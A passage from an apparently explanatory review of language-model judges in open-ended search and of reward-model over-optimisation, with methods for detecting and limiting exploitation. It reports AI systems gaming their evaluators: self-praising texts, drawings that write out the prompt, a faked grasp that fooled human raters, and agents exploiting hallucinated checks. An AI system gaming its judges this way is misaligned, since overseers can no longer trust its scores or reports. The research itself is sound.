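A bias can affect a search even when it changes no verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which, much like QDAIF's judge, return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. On about a fifth of the prompts, cues such as tone and answer order shifted the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. If a search uses the probability as its score, each of these shifts can change which candidate survives.

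A search can find a judge's bias on its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revised an AI agent to raise a judge's score. The score rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the program had found wording that the judge responded to, and imitating it was easier than making the agent's answers more precise.

### Testing a judge on the items a search selects

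As the fooling images showed, a judge can be accurate on ordinary items and still be wrong about the ones a search selects, even if its error rate is very low. Suppose a search produces 10,000 texts, of which 100 are excellent. The judge gives top marks to 95 of these, but also to 1 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 99 texts. It is right about 99 per cent of the time, and a random sample of 200 texts would contain about two mistakes. But the search keeps the 194 texts with top marks, and more than half of those are not excellent. If the search then makes variations on the overrated texts, the proportion that are not excellent is likely to rise.

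Overall agreement can also overstate how well a model chooses between candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and recognising those prompts raised the overall correlation without helping to choose between the answers.

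Landesberg measured how useful the judge was for choosing:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

A recovery of 0 means the judge did no better than chance, and a recovery of 1 means it always found the best answer. GPT-5 reached 0.21. One reason was that it used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in 67 per cent of cases. In a separate test, asking directly which of two answers was better raised recovery from 0.21 to 0.61, though some pairs were deliberately easy. MAP-Elites makes the same sort of choice, because candidates compete only within a cell. Agreement within cells is therefore the figure to report for a system like QDAIF.

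Landesberg tested a single round of selection, while a search repeats it thousands of times. A study of that situation could work as follows:

1. Run the search and save every candidate with its score. Run it again with parents picked at random, so that weak writing is not mistaken for an effect of selection.
2. At several stages of both runs, draw candidates from the top, middle and bottom of the judge's scores within each cell, with extra ones from the very top.
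3. Mix in comparable work by people, and hide the scores and origins from the raters.
4. Have several people rate each item, which also shows how much they disagree.
5. Check whether human ratings keep rising with the judge's score, and whether this changes at later stages.

If the judge is sound, people should also give their highest ratings to the items it scores highest, at every stage of the search. If the search is exploiting the judge, human ratings of the top-scoring group should level off or fall while the judge's scores keep rising, and the run with random parents should not show the same pattern.

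*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) ran a similar test of selected items using computer programs, with 16 candidates per problem and unit tests to check which were correct. Interestingness has no unit tests, so people have to rate the items. Testing 50 items from each of three score bands at four stages, with five ratings per item, would take 3,000 ratings. At ten ratings per person, that would require 300 people, nearly five times as many as rated the competition problems on Prolific.

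## What makes a judge easier or harder to exploit

Few searches have had such a thorough check, but their designs still give some clues about what makes a judge exploitable. The table compares the main cases.

| System and what the model judges | Judge | Role | What the search can change | Size of the search | Outside check | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI: training tasks in Crafter | GPT-3 | Filter | Choice from a fixed list | 1,128 tasks | The researchers' own labels | None known |
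| Fooling images: pictures | AlexNet | Ranking | Pixels or CPPNs | 5,000 to 20,000 generations | Researchers' inspection | Strong |
| CLIPMasterPrints: pictures | CLIP | Ranking (evolution) | Input to an image decoder | Over 500,000 images | Scores of real photographs | Strong, and deliberate |
| CLIPDraw: drawings | CLIP | Target for gradients | 256 strokes | 250 steps | Researchers' inspection | Prompts written into drawings |
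| QDAIF: stories and opinions | 70-billion-parameter language model | Ranking | Any short text | 2,000 texts | Blind human ratings | Strong without seeds |
| Motif: game messages | Llama 2, distilled | Reward | An agent's behaviour | Continuous play | Game score, recordings of play | Loops without the message count |
| SENSEI: images of a scene | GPT-4, distilled | Reward | An agent's behaviour | Up to 1 million steps | Task success | Waiting at the chest without the uncertainty bonus |
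| ASAL: life-like automata | CLIP | Ranking | 18 yes-or-no entries | 262,144 rules | Yin's replication test | None known |
| ASAL: Lenia atlas | CLIP | Ranking | Rules and starting pattern | 3.2 million simulations | Researchers' inspection | None known |
| ASAL++: Lenia | CLIP, with targets from Gemma-3 | Ranking | Rules and starting pattern | 16,000 steps | Researchers' inspection | Unclear |
| Expedition & Expansion: Flow-Lenia | CLIP | Ranking | 235 parameters | 10,000 steps | A second network, DINO | Variety collapsed under strong selection |
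| Model-run Picbreeder: pictures | Vision-language models | Ranking | CPPNs | About 300 images a session | Archive made by people | Noisy images, suspected |

Exploitation looks most common where the search can shape its candidates freely, as QDAIF does with texts. It looks least likely in OMNI, which could only choose tasks from a list. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were far too hard. OMNI's agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 when it chose tasks by learning progress alone. It did about as well as an agent that used a perfect judge built for comparison.

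But OMNI differs from QDAIF in almost every column of the table. Its judge was a filter, the boring tasks were obvious repeats, and no task could evolve to suit the judge. We can't tell from the table which of these explanations is right. The table also doesn't separate whether a judge was exploited from how likely anyone was to notice. QDAIF had blind human ratings that could reveal a bad text with a high score, while in the Lenia atlas only the researchers looked at the results.

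Search size alone explains little about how easily a judge is exploited, since QDAIF's problems appeared within 2,000 texts, while ASAL's atlas took more than 3 million simulations.

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence than comparisons across studies. Of three kinds of search used to attack the same CLIP model, the one that could use gradients freely did best. The same writer produced worse texts with an embedding judge than with a judge that answered questions. In Flow-Lenia, selecting more strongly for CLIP's novelty score was enough to cause problems.

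Freedom in what a search can produce also makes a judge easier to exploit only if the search method can use it. Evolution was much worse at finding images that AlexNet scored highly when it mutated separate pixels than when it used CPPNs, but following gradients on pixels worked better than either. So high-scoring pixel images existed, but random mutation rarely found them.

### A numerical example

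Suppose each candidate has a true value G, and the judge scores it as G + ξ, where ξ is the judge's error. G and ξ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search draws some candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winner's expected score is √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score, 2.29 points, is true value and the other half is error. In this benign form of Goodhart's law, the judge overrates the winner, but the winner is still far better than a typical candidate, and a larger search would find a better one.

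Now suppose the judge also has a rare flaw and wrongly adds 10 points to one candidate in 500, regardless of its true value. The chance that n candidates include at least one of these is:

P = 1 − (499/500)ⁿ

| Candidates | Winner's true value without the flaw | Chance of at least one flawed candidate | Winner's true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 2% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 18% | 1.46 |
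| 1,000 | 2.29 | 86% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | Nearly 100% | 1.31 |

A search of 10 candidates rarely includes a flawed one, but a search of 1,000 does 86 per cent of the time. A flawed candidate then almost always wins, with an average true value of only about 0.4. The 0.64 in the table is higher because it also includes the runs with no flawed candidate.

The result improves again at 10,000 because there are then about 20 flawed candidates, and the search picks one of the better ones. This recovery depends on the flaw adding the same 10 points to each. If the bonus varied widely, the search would mostly select for the size of the bonus.

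An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and true value falls only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a random sample of 200 candidates has a 67 per cent chance of containing no flawed ones.

The example also shows why a filter is safer than a ranking. If the search of 1,000 picks at random from the 50 highest scores instead of taking the top one, the expected true value is about 1.4, more than twice as high. But with a judge that doesn't have the flaw, the same change lowers the expected true value from 2.29 to about 1.5. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, a method that tries to manage this trade-off by estimating the shape of the distribution of top scores and using it to decide how cautiously to select.

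The example assumes independent draws, which understates the risk. An evolutionary search copies its winners, so a flaw that has won once can soon become much more common than one in 500.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

The best measurements of this effect come from work on chatbots. A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a search optimizes hard for such a model's score. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models, called proxies, on those labels.

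Gao and colleagues then selected answers with the proxies and scored the selected answers with the gold model. In one method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the numerical example. The gold score rose and then fell, following this formula:

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The distance d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model normally writes. It is 2.43 when selecting from 1,000 answers and 3.16 when selecting from 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores.

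Their analysis includes the bell-curve case from the example. With that kind of error alone, the true value is always a fixed share of the score and cannot fall as the score rises, so the decline must have had another cause. They attributed it mainly to the extremal case of Goodhart's law. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

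Later results show that the decline still occurs, but not always. *APLOT* (2025) reports that the gold score rose steadily over the whole range tested when the proxy was trained with a new method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, each choosing from up to 405 answers. The standard model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model rated the standard model's choices lowest.

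*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a written list of criteria, which is closer to QDAIF's instructions. During training on medical questions, the gold score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

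A flawed judge does not always cause true quality to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the candidates perfectly, even though every score is wrong. It also summarises a 2025 analysis in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. In the numerical example, a single flaw causes true quality to rise, fall and then recover, so a researcher who stopped at 100 candidates would see only the rise.

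Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far more feedback postpones the problem. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, let each proxy choose from up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the best gold score it reached. In their theory, the gain has an upper limit of about:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(pM)])

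Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance d, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), only more feedback can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. The best gold scores followed √(ln M) closely, and √(ln M) grows by only 40 per cent when M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, but even then each equal gain would take many more comparisons than the last.

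These studies use models as the gold standard, so they miss any errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. They also measure the quality of answers to prompts. Judging interestingness in an open-ended search is harder because the search keeps moving towards candidates unlike anything in the judge's training data.

### Updating the judge with human feedback

In their paper on OMNI, Zhang and colleagues predicted that any model of interestingness would show flaws once a search optimised against it, for example if someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting. They proposed collecting human ratings of the model's output and retraining the model as often as necessary. They called this Open-Endedness with Human Feedback but did not test it.

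Gao and colleagues estimated what repeated updates would achieve in reinforcement learning. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score rises by:

β × d × ln k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds. Updates do not reduce ordinary random error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

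Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, tested updates during an actual quality-diversity search. Their method, QDHF, learns the dimensions of the MAP-Elites grid from comparisons. An evaluator sees three items and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. A small network then gives each item a position z, and training reduces this loss:

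loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

D is the distance between two positions, and the evaluator has judged item 2 more similar to item 1 than item 3 is. The loss is zero when item 3 is farther from item 1 than item 2 is, by at least the margin m. If m is 1, and items 2 and 3 are at distances 2 and 2.5 from item 1, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls item 2 closer to item 1 and pushes item 3 away.

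Ding and colleagues learned the dimensions either once, from random candidates, or repeatedly, updating them as the search found better candidates. The table gives the QD scores for both methods, measured by true position.

| Task | What counts | Learned once | Updated | True positions used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Everything found | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Robot arm | Final archive | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
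| Maze | Everything found | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze | Final archive | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

Updating the learned measure helped a great deal with the robot arm. In the maze, it improved the search as a whole but not the final archive. These results support the idea that a measure learned from early candidates fits later ones poorly. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, because QDHF learns which items are similar and takes their quality from a separate measure. The feedback in both tasks was also simulated from the true positions, so it contained no human error.

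In a third task, which generated images, the feedback came from a model trained on human judgments of similarity. Fifty evaluators chose QDHF's images 58.4 per cent of the time and the highest-scoring images from ordinary generation 31.9 per cent of the time. That comparison did not include a version without updates.

Human feedback takes the least effort when people rate the candidates the search selects. In the numerical example, a person rating random candidates would have to look at about 500 to find a flawed one, while someone who looked only at the winner of a 1,000-candidate search would find one 86 per cent of the time. But repairing one flaw does not rule out others, so people have to keep rating candidates for as long as the search runs.

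### Several judges

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using several models, in the hope that their blind spots would be unrelated. In the numerical example, suppose a second judge also overrates one candidate in 500, independently of the first, and the search uses the lower of the two scores. A candidate then gets too high a score only if both judges overrate it, which happens for one candidate in 250,000. The chance of finding an overrated candidate among 1,000 falls from 86 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

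How the search combines the scores matters. If it averaged them, a mistake by either judge would still add 5 points to a candidate's score, and nearly every search of 1,000 candidates would contain one that gained this way. Nguyen and colleagues' search averaged three classifiers and still fooled them.

The 0.4 per cent figure also depends on the errors being independent. If the second judge makes a tenth of the first judge's mistakes, the chance rises to 18 per cent. If it makes half of them, the chance is 63 per cent, and if it makes all of them, the chance stays at 86 per cent.

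Language models do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, or 51 in total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

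With k = 9 judges and a correlation ρ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, the wording of the prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

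Neither study tested interestingness or the rare, extreme errors that a search looks for, so the correlation could be higher or lower in those cases. Using several judges also multiplies the compute needed for each evaluation. Taking the lowest score has another drawback when the judges' preferences differ, because a candidate with one high score and one low score will lose to a candidate with two acceptable scores.

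### Seeds, examples and minimal criteria

Good starting examples can keep a search near the kind of work people want. They raised human ratings in most of QDAIF's searches but not all, so they are not a reliable protection. They also make the output somewhat less original, since the model generating it tends to borrow from them.

QDAIF's judge normally classified a story's genre from an instruction alone, and people rated the resulting stories 3.43 out of 5 on average. Another test added examples to the instruction. The average rating was 3.10 with two examples, 3.93 with four and 4.03 with eight, but agreement between the judge and people about genre fell from 80 per cent to between 50 and 67 per cent. Each average comes from only five stories, and it is unclear why examples of genre would improve quality while making the genre labels less accurate.

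A minimal criterion is a requirement that a candidate must meet to survive. For QDAIF's stories, a program could reject any text that mentions only one of the two characters or starts with a book title. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests such constraints but does not test them. In the numerical example, a check that catches nine out of ten flawed candidates would reduce the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 from 86 to 18 per cent.

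A hand-written check catches only problems that someone has thought of. It can also contain a loophole, like the NetHack check that accepted a hallucinated oracle. If it is too strict, it may throw out the unpromising intermediate steps that novelty search tries to preserve.

### Restricted substrates

ASAL's simple automata led to little exploitation of CLIP, probably because they cannot produce most of the images that CLIP overrates. But no one has run a controlled test of this, with the same judge and search method on progressively more flexible substrates and people rating the results.

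The attacks on CLIP suggest that restrictions on the search have to be tight, since Freiberger and colleagues fooled CLIP with only small changes to an ordinary picture. The kind of restriction also matters. Drawing with strokes, as CLIPDraw does, worked better than changing pixels freely, but the strokes could still form words.

Restrictions also exclude good results. For example, ASAL could not find a caterpillar in Particle Life when there were too few particles. This is a serious drawback for open-ended search, because a substrate simple enough to prevent exploitation may soon run out of interesting results.

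### A judge held back for checking

A researcher can keep one judge out of the search and use it only to score the results. The gold model has this role in the reward-model studies, and DINO had it in Flow-Lenia. In the numerical example, the first judge gives a flawed winner a score above 10, while a second judge without the same flaw would give it about 0.4 on average.

A held-back judge can show when to stop, though it doesn't prevent exploitation. In the medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, the gold score would have supported stopping around step 240, while the training score gave no reason to stop. The check also takes little compute, because the held-back judge only has to score a sample of the winners.

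The main weakness of a held-back judge is shared error, since two similar models may overrate the same candidates. The judge also loses its independence if researchers use it too often. If they run a search with 100 different settings and keep the run that the held-back judge scores highest, they are selecting partly for that judge's errors. Human raters avoid most of the errors that models share, but using their scores too often creates the same problem, and their limited time restricts how often they can check a search.

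## Whether a learned judge is an objective

Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search to avoid the problems of objectives, and both later co-wrote *OMNI*. If a foundation model's judgment is an objective, it may bring those problems back. But objectives have at least two problems, and a judge of interestingness may have only one of them.

### Deception and exploitation

An objective is deceptive when following the score leads away from the goal or, as Lehman and Stanley put it, when it is "actively pointing the wrong way". In their experiment with the two-legged robot, one version of the search scored robots on how far they travelled in 15 seconds. A robot that throws itself forward can outscore one that starts to step rhythmically and then topples over, so selection tends to discard the rhythm that walking needs. More than 40 per cent of the runs that selected on distance ended in gaits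 of fewer than four steps. The best robots from all the distance runs averaged 2.88 metres, compared with 4.04 metres for novelty search.

Exploitation means that the search gets a high score without producing what the designers wanted. The falling robots weren't doing this. A robot that fell after three metres had travelled three metres, and one that walked ten would have scored higher. The measure scored finished robots correctly, and its only fault was in selecting which early attempts to keep. When a text that merely praises itself scores 0.998 as a story, however, the score is wrong for the finished result.

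More searching can help with deception, because the right result still has the best score and a broader search may reach it. But it can make exploitation worse. In the numerical example, the winner from 1,000 candidates was worse on average than the winner from 100.

| Score | Deception | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal of the maze | Dead ends near the goal trap the search | None seen in the maze |
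| Novelty of the end position | No goal to be led away from | Robots wander outside the walls |
| A model's judgment of interestingness | Possible if the model finds useful early steps dull | Texts praise themselves, drawings spell out the prompt |

A judge of interestingness has an advantage when an objective is deceptive. FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, reading notes on a 2015 book by Stanley and Lehman, includes their example of the vacuum tube. The first computers depended on vacuum tubes, which people had developed for other purposes. A search that scored inventions by their resemblance to a computer would have discarded the tube, while one that scored them by interestingness might have kept it.

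The advantage depends on the judge's taste. The same notes mention the flatworm, an ancestor whose bilateral symmetry was an early step towards animals that write poetry, but a judge could easily find it dull. The experts who rated research ideas could not reliably tell which ones would turn out well, so a model that copied human taste perfectly would still miss some stepping stones. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining* (2012) warns that adding a deceptive objective to a novelty search, even partially, can reintroduce deception. A judge that strongly prefers finished, polished work could have the same effect.

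Giving up the goal does not prevent exploitation. *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration* describes a process that trains an agent on an endless series of mazes while enlarging its memory. The process could score highly for novelty forever, but the agent would only learn to solve mazes. Lehman and Stanley saw this problem in their own maze, where a search can keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places long after one has reached the goal. They called such results underwhelming to a human observer.

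### The case that the judge restores an objective

If a model's weights and prompt stay the same, it works as a fixed scoring function. It gives the same candidate in the same context the same score, or the same distribution of scores if its answers vary. Selection favours whatever raises that score, whether the designers call it fitness, novelty or interestingness. This is true even of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley say "explicitly maximizes novelty" and *Objectives Are All You Need* describes as "simply optimizing for novelty".

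QDAIF's quality score is the clearest case of a learned judge serving as an objective. The judge was not given the archive, so a story that earned 0.9 at the start of a run would also have earned 0.9 at the end. The search for stories about heroic spies and politicians reached a QD score of 19.6 out of 20, so by this measure it was 98 per cent complete, although this kind of search is meant to continue indefinitely.

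Stepney (2025) raises a related objection in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*. She argues that adaptation will converge unless the pressure on an evolving system can change as the system changes. A frozen judge does not meet that requirement.

### The case against

An objective, in Lehman and Stanley's sense, describes where a search should end up. Zhang and colleagues compare interestingness to the American judge Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". A model that can recognise an interesting task when one appears does not have to describe the final task in advance, so its judgment need not be an objective in this sense.

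The judgment can also change as the search goes on. Zhang and colleagues give rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations as an example of a dull pursuit. OMNI's prompt lists what the agent already does well, so the model could accept the first rearrangement and reject the next. With an ordinary objective, a designer could in principle rank every candidate before the search began, but OMNI's ranking depends on what the agent has learned so far. Stanley and Lehman make the same point about novelty in their book, where they argue that what counts as "better" changes over time.

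OMNI also only filters tasks, so the search has no score to maximize, but a program that wrote its own tasks could still learn which ones pass the filter.

### A moving comparison with a fixed sense of difference

The claim that the comparison moves is true, but the rule for making it does not. A search that compares candidates with an archive repeats two steps:

1. Choose the candidate x with the highest score s(x, A), where A is the archive.
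2. Add x to A.

The archive A grows, while the function s stays the same and determines which differences count.

Suppose an embedding records a simulated creature's body plan and surface grain. A mutation can change the body plan by 1 unit or the grain by 3, and the search keeps whichever mutant is farther from its nearest neighbour in the archive. If the grain can increase without limit, the search will increase it every time. Each new creature will be at least 3 units from every earlier one, so none will count as a repeat, even though the body plan never changes.

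If the grain can only range from 0 to 9, the same search starts at 0 and moves to 3, 6 and 9. Every further change of grain lands on an occupied value, so the search picks a new body plan instead.

A growing archive therefore protects only against exploits with a limited number of variations, because the search cannot get credit for the same one twice. This matches the maze results, since the closed maze limited the area in which to stop and the open maze did not. In Flow-Lenia, strong selection still produced variety measured by CLIP but not by DINO, despite comparison with an archive.

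A language model has an advantage over a distance formula because, if its prompt includes the archive, it might detect that the last ten creatures differ only in grain and rate the eleventh as boring. But that ability also comes from fixed training, and the model can use only as much of the archive as fits in its prompt. In *Expedition & Expansion*, o4-mini received past goals and pictures from the archive, and most of its published goals from one run still mentioned red or green.

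An objective can be deceptive because it has a destination, an outcome the search is meant to reach. A judge of interestingness can have no destination and still apply a fixed rule that a search can exploit. How far the search can exploit that rule depends on the judge's role and on how freely the search can vary the features the judge misjudges.

### Open-endedness relative to an observer

The definition by Hughes and colleagues makes the role of the observer explicit. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, meaning how badly an observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts artifact T. E stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The two conditions are:

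**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

**Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The table shows invented losses that fit both conditions.

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Losses rise from left to right because later artifacts are harder to predict, and fall from top to bottom because experience helps the observer predict them. A television showing static fails on novelty, because the losses stop rising once the observer has learned how the static is distributed. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

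Hughes and colleagues add that the observer must fix the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent others and declare the system open-ended. This rule makes the definition usable for measurement, but it also prevents the observer from changing its idea of what matters when something unexpected appears.

An observer's fixed loss does no harm while the observer only watches the system. Hughes and colleagues distinguish this external observer from a proxy observer, which sits inside the system and guides it towards things the external observer should find novel and learnable. They cite Motif and OMNI as early evidence that foundation models can act as proxies. Once a proxy guides the search, its judgment becomes part of the specification, and the search can produce things that the proxy rates highly but no other observer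 does.

The definition allows any observer, including an AI system. If a search fills an archive with patterns that are new and learnable to a model but monotonous to people, the system is open-ended for the model but not for the people. This difference alone does not make the patterns an exploit. Calling them an exploit implies that the people's judgment should have prevailed over the model's.

Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority because they think AI research should produce things of value to individuals and society. This leaves open which people should judge. In their example of Go, an oracle who knew the perfect strategy would never find a new version of AlphaZero novel, while an average player would eventually become unable to learn from it, and an expert could keep learning for longer. A designer who wants to recognise an exploit should therefore decide before the run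 whose judgment counts and for what purpose. Otherwise it is too easy to call the same baseball pattern an error or a work of art after it has appeared.

### The argument that open-endedness cannot be quantified

Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, argue that trying to quantify open-endedness "misses the point" because any measure depends on a model of how the system behaves. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure will no longer capture what matters. They recommend studying the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead of relying on a number.

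The argument is easier to follow with a classification from Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, which Stepney explains in her later overview. It has three levels of novelty:

- Variation is a new instance of something the model already covers, such as a cell of a new size.
- Innovation requires a change to the model, for example when one kind of cell starts to prey on another and the model had no such relationship.
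- Transformation, originally called emergence, requires a new concept, for example when cells combine into a body and the only individuals in the model were single cells.

A system counts as open-ended only if it keeps producing innovations and transformations. By this standard, ASAL's search through 262,144 automaton rules explores variations in a space the researchers defined beforehand, even if some of the patterns are surprising.

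Stepney and Hickinbotham support the argument with eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of instructions copy one another. The runs originally tested whether spreading the strings out in space protects them from parasites. It did, and the strings also developed a range of unexpected behaviours in their arms race with the parasites. The researchers started with general measures but had to develop new ones for particular innovations.

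Other researchers continue to measure open-endedness. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) proposes formal criteria, and *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* states that information theory can characterise the degree of open-endedness. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Channon that classifies systems by trends in adaptive novelty, accumulated adaptive success, diversity and complexity. *The Importance of Open-Endedness* (Taylor, 2020) discusses Hintze's 2019 claim that a simple program satisfies every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution, and that researchers should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity properly. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025)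 noted that the definition of open-endedness was still under debate.

Hughes and colleagues reject Stepney and Hickinbotham's conclusion. They argue that a claim about open-endedness becomes objective once researchers fix the observer, and that researchers can test it by checking how well people predict the system. This answers part of the argument well, because their observer keeps learning and doesn't need a list of possible innovations. But their observer's loss function stays fixed, so if an artifact matters because of a feature the loss ignores, the observer could predict everything else about the artifact and miss its importance.

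The disagreement is smaller for searches of limited length. Stepney and Hickinbotham say that an open-ended system will *eventually* outgrow its model, and Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a certain time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. A frozen judge may be adequate for a run of a few weeks. For a search without a planned end, Stepney and Hickinbotham's approach implies that people have to keep checking whether the judge's criteria still cover what the search produces.

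### Discovery or gaming

An unexpected result with a high score may be a discovery or an exploit, and surprise alone doesn't distinguish them. A practical test is whether informed people still value the result once they know how it was produced. "Informed" here means that they understand both the field and the purpose of the search. The test has three steps:

1. Show them the result among comparable ones, without its score, and ask how much they value it.
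2. Explain how it came about, including what raised its score.
3. Ask again, and check whether the explanation changed their answer.

Some exploits fail at once, as when people gave the self-praising story the lowest rating without needing an explanation. The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object shows why the other two steps are necessary, because its evaluators approved of the grasp until they learned it was an illusion. The NetHack agent's routine also looks like success until you learn that the agent was hallucinating. The routine is ingenious, and a researcher who collects software faults would value it highly, but it is useless to someone who wanted an agent that could navigate a dungeon.

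AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, is a good example of a discovery. Professionals would rarely have considered some of its moves. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that people improved their play by learning from it, so the moves became more valuable on closer study. They also mention a search that found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat copies of AlphaZero. Someone looking for weaknesses in a Go program would call these strategies a discovery, but someone hoping to understand the game more deeply might not.

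An explanation can also raise the value of a result, as when a researcher learns that a simple local rule produced a dividing cell.

In this test, people may mark a result down just because a machine made it, so the comparison items should include machine-made ones produced without a shortcut. People may also miss the value of a stepping stone, as they could have with the vacuum tube, so a search can store rejected results separately and have people look at them again later. If informed people disagree, the designer should record the disagreement instead of averaging their judgments.

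The test becomes harder as results become more complex, because nobody can give an informed opinion about something they don't understand. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system stops being open-ended for people when they can no longer understand its artifacts, and want such systems to explain their results. Those explanations would need checking too, because a search rewarded for convincing explanations could learn to exploit the people who judge them.
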